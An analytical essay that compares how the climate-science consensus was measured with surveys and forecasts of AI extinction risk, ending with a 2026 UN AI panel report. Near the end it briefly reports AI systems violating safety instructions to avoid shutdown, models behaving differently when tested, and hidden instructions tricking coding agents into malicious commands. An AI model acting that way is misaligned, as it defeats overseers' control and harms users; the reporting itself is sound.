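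### Findings since 2021

In September 2025 the US National Academies published a report on greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency was then considering whether to withdraw its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare. The academies' committee concluded that the finding had been accurate, that the evidence for it had grown stronger, and that the harm was no longer open to scientific dispute. In 2001 the US academy had thought human activities probably caused most of the recent warming, but could not rule out that a significant part was natural.

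People's values partly determine what they consider harm and how much of it they will tolerate, but few would deny that deaths from heat count as harm.

In their latest annual estimate, published in June 2026, Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and observed warming at 1.39 °C. For the decade from 2016 to 2025, they estimate 1.24 °C of human-caused warming and 1.26 °C of observed warming.

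They also repeated the IPCC's calculation for 2010–2019 with newer data and methods. The best estimate was again 1.07 °C, and the bottom of the range rose from 0.8 to 0.9 °C. The estimate of human-caused warming in 2017 changed more, from 1.0 °C in a 2018 IPCC report to 1.12 °C, because both the methods and the temperature data have changed since then. A revision of that size matters a great deal to a government trying to keep warming below 1.5 °C, but it doesn't change the conclusion that people caused most of the warming.

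Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030, so other scientists can check the forecast within a few years.

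## What the 97 per cent figure for climate agreement measures

The IPCC chooses who writes its reports, so people who distrust it may ask whether other climate scientists agree with those writers. The best-known answer, 97%, comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), which sorted the abstracts (short summaries) of 11,944 research papers by what their authors wrote about the cause of global warming. Critics have argued about the figure ever since, mostly over which claim it supports.

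### How Cook and colleagues got 97.1%

Cook and colleagues searched a database of journal articles for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global climate change" or "global warming". They recruited 24 volunteers through Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it or where it appeared. At first they disagreed on a third of the abstracts. After comparing their reasons they still disagreed on 16%, and a third person settled those ratings.

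The 2013 paper combined the ratings into broad groups. Cook and colleagues gave the number at each rating level in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014).

| Level | Position in the abstract | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | Humans are causing warming, with no amount given | 922 |
| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
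| 4a | No position | 7,930 |
| 4b | The cause is uncertain | 40 |
| 5 | Implies that humans have had little effect | 54 |
| 6 | Plays down or rejects human causes, with no amount given | 15 |
| 7 | Humans caused less than half of the warming | 9 |

Levels 1 to 3 contain 3,896 abstracts, or 32.6% of the total. Levels 5 to 7 contain 78, or 0.7%. About two-thirds of the abstracts take no position, and Cook and colleagues left these out of the main calculation:

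3,896 ÷ (3,896 + 40 + 78) = 97.1%

The 40 uncertain abstracts are an estimate, which Cook and colleagues made by rereading a random 1,000 of those without a clear position.

### "Some" and "most"

The three endorsing levels cover claims of very different strength. Level 1 covers statements that people caused more than half of the warming. Cook and colleagues' example for level 2 is a sentence saying that greenhouse gas emissions "contribute to global climate change", which a scientist who thought people had caused a fifth of the warming could write. Their example for level 3 is a remark that storing carbon in soil is important for limiting climate change, which implies that carbon dioxide contributes to warming without indicating how much.

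The 97.1% shows agreement that people are causing more than a trivial amount of warming, because the volunteers counted abstracts that played down the human effect as rejections. But the scale treats the middle of the range inconsistently. If an author wrote that people had caused 30% of the warming, the abstract would be at level 7, among the rejections. If the same author wrote only that people contribute to warming, without giving a number, the abstract would probably be at level 2, among the endorsements.

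In their introduction, Cook and colleagues set out to measure agreement that human activity is "very likely causing most" of the current warming, but they reported agreement that "humans are causing global warming".

Some critics of mainstream climate science took advantage of the weaker wording. The climate scientist Roy Spencer told the US Congress that he was part of the 97%. According to Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust*, the volunteers had rated five of his papers, found no position in four, and classed the fifth as minimising human influence. That put him in the other 3%, although he may well have agreed with the sentence as he understood it.

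### How the same abstracts gave 0.3%

*Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015) counted only abstracts endorsing the claim that people caused most of the warming since 1950, and put agreement at 0.3%. Christopher Monckton, a British climate sceptic and one of the paper's co-authors, explained the calculation in a longer manuscript, *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*. He started with the 64 abstracts at level 1, decided after reading them that 23 did not make the claim, and divided the remaining 41 by all 11,944 abstracts.

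Monckton had a good point about the 64 abstracts. The number is small and bears directly on the claim in Cook and colleagues' introduction, but they left it out of their paper. His division is much harder to defend, because it treats every abstract that did not state a human share as failing to agree. By the same method, only the 9 abstracts at level 7 (0.08%) reject the claim, and over 99% of the literature is on neither side.

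It makes more sense to measure agreement that humans caused most of the warming by comparing the abstracts that put the human share above half with those that put it below.

| Abstracts counted as agreeing | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,896 at levels 1 to 3 | 4,014 that address the cause | 97.1% |
| 3,896 at levels 1 to 3 | All 11,944 | 32.6% |
| 64 at level 1 | All 11,944 | 0.5% |
| 41 that Monckton accepted | All 11,944 | 0.3% |
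| 64 at level 1 | 73 at levels 1 and 7 | 88% |

Skeptical Science made the last comparison with slightly different counts, 65 out of 75, and got 87%. Either way, the sample is far too small to represent a whole field.

Monckton also argued that counting how many scientists agree has no place in science, because a hypothesis gains credibility by surviving tests. Climate scientists should settle the matter among themselves that way, but voters and ministers can't rerun the attribution studies, so they have to rely partly on the conclusions of people who can.

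### What the silent papers' authors thought

Cook and colleagues expected most abstracts not to mention the cause of global warming. Scientists use the limited space in an abstract for what is new, so geologists seldom restate that continents move, and someone who studies how warming affects fish has no reason to explain why the planet is warming.

Authors who stated no position might also have doubted that humans were causing warming. To check, Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers, this time using the full text. They received ratings for 2,142 papers. Among the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed the view that humans are causing warming.

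The change from abstract to full paper is more informative than the matching percentage. Volunteers found 791 endorsements and 12 rejections in the abstracts of these 2,142 papers. The scientists who wrote the papers rated them in full and reported 1,342 endorsements and 39 rejections. The abstracts had therefore left out some dissent but far more agreement, with 27 more rejections and 551 more endorsements in the full papers, a ratio of about one to twenty.

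The authors' ratings also give some support to the stronger claim. Authors rated 237 papers as putting the human share of warming either above or below half, and 228 of these (96%) were rated as above half. However, only 14% of the authors Cook and colleagues emailed sent ratings, and they may have differed from those who did not reply.

### Tol's objections

The economist Richard Tol raised different problems in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He pointed out that most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or about policy. An expert on carbon taxes who mentions human-caused warming has usually accepted other people's findings without investigating the cause. Among papers that took a position, Tol calculated that 99.4% of those on impacts and on cutting emissions endorsed human causes, compared with 92.8% of those on research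 methods and past climates.

Tol concluded that Cook and colleagues had measured "a vote of confidence" that climate researchers in general gave to the smaller group who study causes. This seems right, and it makes the 97% less impressive as a count of independent judgements, because many of the authors were relying on the specialists, as the academies did in 2005.

Tol's best-known number, 91% agreement, is less convincing. He used the volunteers' disagreements to estimate that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong, then corrected for this to get 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that his correction created about 300 rejections that nobody had found. It treated 55% of the abstracts wrongly rated as taking no position as rejections. When the volunteers resolved their disagreements, 1.8% of the abstracts wrongly rated this way turned out to be rejections.

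The difference matters because the group without a clear position is large. It contains 7,970 abstracts, so an error rate of 6.7% means about 534 mistakes. Under Tol's assumption, correcting them adds 293 rejections to the original 78. At the observed rate, correcting them adds only about 10, and agreement stays at 97%.

Tol wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct", but that Cook and colleagues had failed to demonstrate it. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he still wanted tests for differences between the volunteers, but thought that resolving such problems would make Cook and colleagues' estimate the best available.

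### Counting silence as agreement

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise with newer papers. They found 88,125 published between 2012 and November 2020, picked 3,000 at random, and removed 282 that were not about the climate itself. Four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical of human-caused warming, so they put agreement at 99.85%.

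Lynas and colleagues' figure counts every paper that did not dispute human causes as agreeing, including 1,869 whose abstracts took no position. They argued that researchers who doubted human causes would be unlikely to publish many studies of the impacts of climate change without mentioning their doubts. When they left out the papers that took no position, as Cook and colleagues had done, they got 99.5%. Only 19 abstracts stated that people were the main cause.

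Counting silence as agreement is a risky general rule. Most computer science papers don't mention human extinction, so under this rule nearly all of their authors would count as agreeing both that AI might cause it and that it could not. Silence is useful evidence only when there is another way to learn what the silent people think. For climate, the authors' ratings of their own papers provide one.

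Lynas and colleagues also searched specifically for dissent, which is a better test. They used software to pick out the 1,000 papers most likely to be sceptical, based on words that were unusually common in the sceptical papers from the 2013 study, such as "cosmic" and "rays". They read those abstracts and found 28 sceptical papers. Together with those in the random sample, that made 31 different sceptical papers out of 88,125. They probably missed some, but they are unlikely to have missed a large body of published opposition.

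### How people strengthened the figure

In 2013, Barack Obama's Twitter account posted that 97% of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". Cook and colleagues had counted papers rather than scientists, and, as Monckton pointed out, none of the levels of endorsement they used to rate the papers concerned danger.

Cook made a similar slip. Econlib reported that the economist David Friedman had found Cook and a co-author later describing the 97% as endorsing the view that human emissions are "the main cause" of warming. Only the 64 abstracts at level 1 had stated that. When Lynas and colleagues published their study, Ramanujan (2021) reported in *More than 99.9% of studies agree* that the papers agreed climate change was "mainly caused by humans". As with the headlines about the 2023 AI statement, each description was stronger than the original count supports. But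 other research strongly supported the claim that people are the main cause of warming, unlike the claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

Others have treated the figure as support for a remedy. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Carbon Brief, in *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress*, that a patient can be confident in a treatment if 97% of specialists recommend it. But Cook and colleagues measured agreement that humans are causing global warming, not agreement on a remedy.

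Mike Hulme, who studies climate and society, argued, roughly, that the 97% figure is irrelevant because it settles none of the most contentious questions about policy. One of Cook's co-authors answered, in Making Science Public's *An accurately informed public is necessary for climate policy* (2013), that the public is more likely to support climate policy if it knows that scientists agree. Both can be right, because people who wrongly think the cause of climate change is in dispute may never discuss what to do about it.

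### Asking scientists directly

Surveys avoid the problem of abstracts that state no position, because researchers can ask every respondent about the same claim. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published an early and much-quoted survey in 2009. Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues reported a more detailed one, from 2012, in *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*. In 2019 Doran helped to repeat the first survey with a stronger question, and Myers, Doran and colleagues published the results in *Consensus revisited* (2021).

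| Survey | Claim | All who answered | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | Human activity is a significant factor in changing temperatures | 82% of about 3,100 Earth scientists | 97% of 77 |
| Verheggen and colleagues | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused over half of the warming since about 1950 | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 |
| Myers and colleagues | The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 91% of 2,548 Earth scientists | 98.7% of 153 |

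Doran and Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take their survey, and about three in ten replied. The 97% figure comes from the 77 respondents who called themselves climate scientists and had recently published mostly on climate change. Of these, 75 said yes when asked whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures. If one fewer had said yes, the figure would have been 96%. The question didn't define how large a contribution counts as "significant".

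Verheggen and colleagues asked what share of recent warming humans had caused. They invited about 6,550 people and counted those with more than ten climate papers as specialists. PBL, the Dutch environmental agency that ran the survey, says in its background report, *Climate science survey questions and responses* (2015), that the survey deliberately included people who had signed statements criticising mainstream climate science. These critics made up almost 5% of the respondents, and about half of them had published on climate only outside peer-reviewed journals, so the level of agreement found among all respondents may be slightly too low.

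The 84% also leaves out about 400 of the 1,868 respondents, who took no position on the share. If they are included, about two-thirds of respondents put the share above half. An economist who studies flood insurance could reasonably answer "I don't know", but that answer doesn't count as agreement.

A survey of American Meteorological Society members by Stenhouse and colleagues shows the effect of stronger wording more clearly, because the same people responded to both claims. Among 124 members who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 93% thought people had contributed to the warming of the past 150 years, while 78% thought people had mostly caused it. Another 10% thought human and natural causes had contributed equally. The 15-percentage-point difference between the two claims may be partly due to the long period, because a member could accept the IPCC's claim about warming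 since the mid-twentieth century and still doubt that people had caused most of the warming since the 1860s.

In all three surveys in the table, specialists agreed more than respondents as a whole. This may be because specialists know the evidence better, or because people who already believe in human-caused warming are more likely to become climate scientists, as Tol suggested about those who study its impacts. These surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

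However, the change over time is hard to explain by self-selection alone. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, 47% of economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, thought human activity was a significant factor. Ten years later, 84% thought it was the main factor, according to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*. Among meteorologists, agreement rose from 64% to 91%. Calling human activity the main factor is a stronger claim than calling it a significant one, so opinion moved even further than these figures suggest, if the two groups of respondents were comparable.

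Agreement among specialists also grew. In 1991 Gallup asked American scientists whether human-induced greenhouse warming was already happening, and 67% of the 97 who were researching global warming said yes. In 2019 Myers and colleagues surveyed 153 confirmed climate experts, and 151 accepted the much stronger claim that people were causing most of the warming, including everyone who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years. Better evidence can explain this growth, but softer wording cannot, because the later claim was stronger.

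## What AI researchers say when asked for probabilities

The 2023 statement assumes a risk of extinction but doesn't give its size. Since then, several groups of researchers have asked AI experts for numbers. Their results can seem to contradict each other, largely because the questions differed. About 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry, yet over a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

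### Two expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have predicted short-term events with unusual accuracy. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but most of humanity could survive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report, gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

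| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and gave the rapid scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70% would put the overall risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Two experts could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the overall risk if they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

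The same experts gave a much higher probability, a median of 62%, to the much weaker claim that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported more alarming figures from a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

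The two panels seem to disagree even about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if the $100 billion event ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by then. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, just one of its 24 risks. But the Delphi experts could also count intangible harms, and Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few high answers can pull up, instead of medians. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

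### Agreeing that researchers should be concerned

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) mostly asked experts whether they agreed with statements. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". The two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

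Those people's views were consistent, just as a doctor can think newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want other doctors to watch for it. But a campaigner could accurately quote the 77% and a sceptic the 43%. Like the 2023 statement, the more popular statement is a recommendation that gives no probability.

Field found that experts tended to fall into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and resist control. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend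 to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found little change in their opinions. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but this result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

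### Where the 3% comes from

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They chose not to ask for probabilities, which they thought hid the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Instead, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

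The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of the answers. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, alignment and control in another 4.0%, and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Some people who gave these last two answers may have had extinction in mind, but even if all of them did, the total would be at most 8.4%.

Karanam, a member of the survey team, wrote an article about the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't show that researchers are unconcerned, because each person was asked for only one worry. By the same reasoning, over 90% of AI researchers would be unconcerned about misinformation, which only 8.8% of the answers mentioned. Yet in a different survey in 2023, 86% of the AI researchers who were asked said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme"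 concern.

Researchers rank extinction against other worries when they name their main one, so their answer can't be inferred from the probability they give extinction, or vice versa. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% may worry more about job losses, because they seem nearly certain and will come sooner. Another who puts it at 1% may still name extinction, because nobody could recover from it. The same group of researchers can therefore include 3% who name existential risk as their main worry and 40% who give it at least a 10% chance.

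### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The 86% comes from the best-known survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people did, a response rate of 15%. The equivalent rate for the London survey is about 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

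Almost every respondent answered the last question in this table and, at random, one of the other three.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
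| Chance that AI better than people at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | About 2,700 | 5% | 9.0% |

The share of people who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% for the last question to 51% for the question about control. The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, an even wider spread than among the ten imaginary experts.

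None of the four questions measures the risk of extinction alone. "Disempowerment" could include a world in which billions of people live on without any say in what happens. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledged in a later defence of it, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that respondents may have given only a small part of their probability to literal extinction. The 2023 statement is about extinction, so the survey doesn't show how likely researchers think that outcome is.

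The last question also asks people to assume that somebody will build AI that outperforms humans at everything. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that not every AI researcher takes this for granted. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took the survey and regretted it, complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Nello Cristianini made the same complaint about the 2023 statement.

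Worried researchers might also have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by leaving risk out of the invitation. It also looked separately at people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median answer was also 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on researchers who were already worried. But it also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject, which is a poor basis for a scientific consensus.

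*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nevertheless cites the survey's 38% figure and the 2023 statement as support for a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. But while 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the other 62% gave a lower one. Only 58% gave at least 5% on the same question. A much weaker claim, such as that the probability is above zero, might come closer to a consensus.

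AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers.

### How the wording moved the answers

The median probability was twice as high for human extinction caused by a failure to control AI as for human extinction caused by AI in any way. The first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

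Wording had a larger effect on answers about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave 2116 as the year for a 50% chance. The format of the question also affected the answers. People who were given a list of probabilities and asked for years expected an even chance of machines mastering every task within 17 years, while those given a list of years and asked for probabilities expected it within 34.

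Grace and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that people who have thought more about AI tend to give slightly higher estimates, even though they have presumably come across other unlikely events. This is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried the lightning example on AI researchers.

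The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard University put nearly the same question to their audience, and the average answer beforehand was 50.5%. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and they picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number.

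Yes-or-no questions reveal even less, because two people who both put the chance at 1% could easily give opposite answers. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three out of five experts answered no.

### The numbers of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected responses from others in the industry.

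Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was over 10%. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction but thought AI could go badly in several ways. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction.

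Hubinger's claim is much more specific than the 2023 statement because it gives an outcome, a minimum probability and a period. A researcher who put the chance at 1% could sign the statement but would have to reject Hubinger's estimate. Coxon's sentence is weaker than it sounds, because even an event with a one-in-a-million chance "could" happen. But he also made a claim about what his colleagues believe, which a confidential survey of the companies' staff could test.

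Hubinger's estimate also conflicts with the views of most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 implies at least a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity by then. The institute's median expert put the chance of that lesser catastrophe at only 5% by 2050, even with rapid progress. Hubinger may know things about unreleased models that the panel did not. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs like his. Neither he nor the panel published a calculation that would show where they differ.

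In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano gave no number. Andrew Ng also used the word "meaningful" in 2023, when he doubted the risk of extinction, and neither of them said what counts as meaningful.

People in the field often call their estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures from 10–25% for Dario Amodei to 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others. Amodei's figure was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive. Figures for the same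 person can also differ between lists. Astral Codex Ten gave Christiano's as 10–20% in 2023, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gave it as about 50%. He may have changed his mind, or the two lists may refer to different outcomes.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the 2023 statement when it came out, and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of other civilisations that built superhuman AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even if no similar asteroid ever has, because they have an accepted model of how asteroids move, but there is no such model of how AI research leads to extinction. The estimates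 therefore rest on personal judgement, which a figure such as "10%" makes look like a measurement.

Different reference classes give very different answers. No technology has yet caused human extinction, which suggests a tiny risk. The Neanderthals and other close relatives of modern humans have all died out, which suggests a large risk for a species that meets a more capable competitor. The choice between these classes depends on whether advanced AI would be more like a tool or a rival, and Field's experts disagreed about that.

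People who take the danger seriously often concede much of this criticism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that estimates of p(doom) are based on no historical data and no standard method. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Climate scientists, by contrast, can draw on attribution studies when asked how much of the warming humans have caused.

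Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because whether they regulate AI heavily or leave it alone, they are acting on some view of the danger. She would rather they use the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She also points out that the surveys disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

Grace's second point is the stronger one, because it depends only on reporting accurately what researchers think. Her first point is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but it doesn't show that 5% is closer to the truth than 0.5%, and she doesn't claim that it does. She recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis of the risk.

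Grace and colleagues also mention that the average of many unreliable guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when the errors cancel out. If three people guess that a 70 kg man weighs 60, 70 and 80 kg, their average is right. Averaging wouldn't remove an error they all shared, such as one from using a scale that reads 10 kg too high. AI researchers read many of the same arguments and news stories, so they may well share some errors.

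In November 2026, Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models' developers had probably trained them on much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to polls, forecasters, researchers or other experts. Because the answers are not independent evidence, their close agreement is very weak support for the 10% figure.

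Forecasters can also point to their record, but it covers shorter-term and more ordinary questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting AI that matches the full range of human abilities, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. In a 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, if ever.

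Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May that year the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, both forecasts already looked too low. People who underestimate how fast AI is improving may also underestimate its dangers, though the same progress could help researchers build better safeguards.

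## What the UN scientific panel asserted about AI in 2026

When Ursula von der Leyen quoted the 2023 statement, she also asked for a body like the IPCC to study AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a similar panel of 40 scientists and other experts from every region. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members serve in a personal capacity, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries.

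The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, ahead of a fuller one due in 2027. The panel's job is to document what scientists agree and disagree about without prescribing policy. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it can't assess whether AI in military command systems might help start a nuclear war.

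### Claims about the present and forecasts

Much of the report is about schools, farms, jobs and languages. Its claims about control mostly concern AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. Some of these claims describe the present, so researchers could check them now. Others are forecasts, and the panel often put the two side by side.

| Claim | Type | What would show it was false |
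|---|---|---|
| There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions | Present | A guarantee that other experts accept |
| Agents have already violated instructions | Present | Proof that every documented case was a mistake |
| In laboratories, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown | Present | Proof that the experiments were faulty |
| Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | Present | A method that works |
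| At the current rate of progress, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | Forecast | A long wait, since "soon" has no date |
| The gap between AI's abilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes | Forecast | Nothing, because "may" fits any outcome |

The first four are assertions about AI, which the 2023 statement lacked. But the first three don't rule out much. Nobody can guarantee that an aeroplane won't crash either, and people fly because they know roughly how rarely it happens. The claim that agents have violated instructions would be true whether they disobey one instruction in three or one in a million. The IPCC's 1995 claim of a "discernible human influence" had the same weakness.

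The fourth claim is stronger, because a single working method would refute it. But the panel didn't specify how well a method must work to count as reliable, or how autonomous a system must be. Elsewhere in the report it wrote that such methods "remain underdeveloped", which could be true even if a few of them work fairly well.

The panel was much more precise about what AI can do. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If leading systems can complete one-hour tasks today, they would complete 64-hour tasks in two years at the faster rate, but only 11-hour tasks at the slower one.

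The panel also reported that attackers who hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read could trick the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. This is the highest rate rather than a typical one, and it measures how easily outsiders can hijack an agent. The panel gave no figure for how often agents disobey their own operators or for the chance of a catastrophe.

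It did explain why such figures are hard to get. The companies that build the most advanced models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform differently. Climate scientists don't have this last problem, because the climate doesn't behave differently when it is measured.

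The panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how far AI would help someone create a pandemic. Loss of control is not on the list. The panel called these areas examples, so the omission may mean nothing, but a reader could easily take it as a sign that the panel was confident in its conclusions about loss of control.

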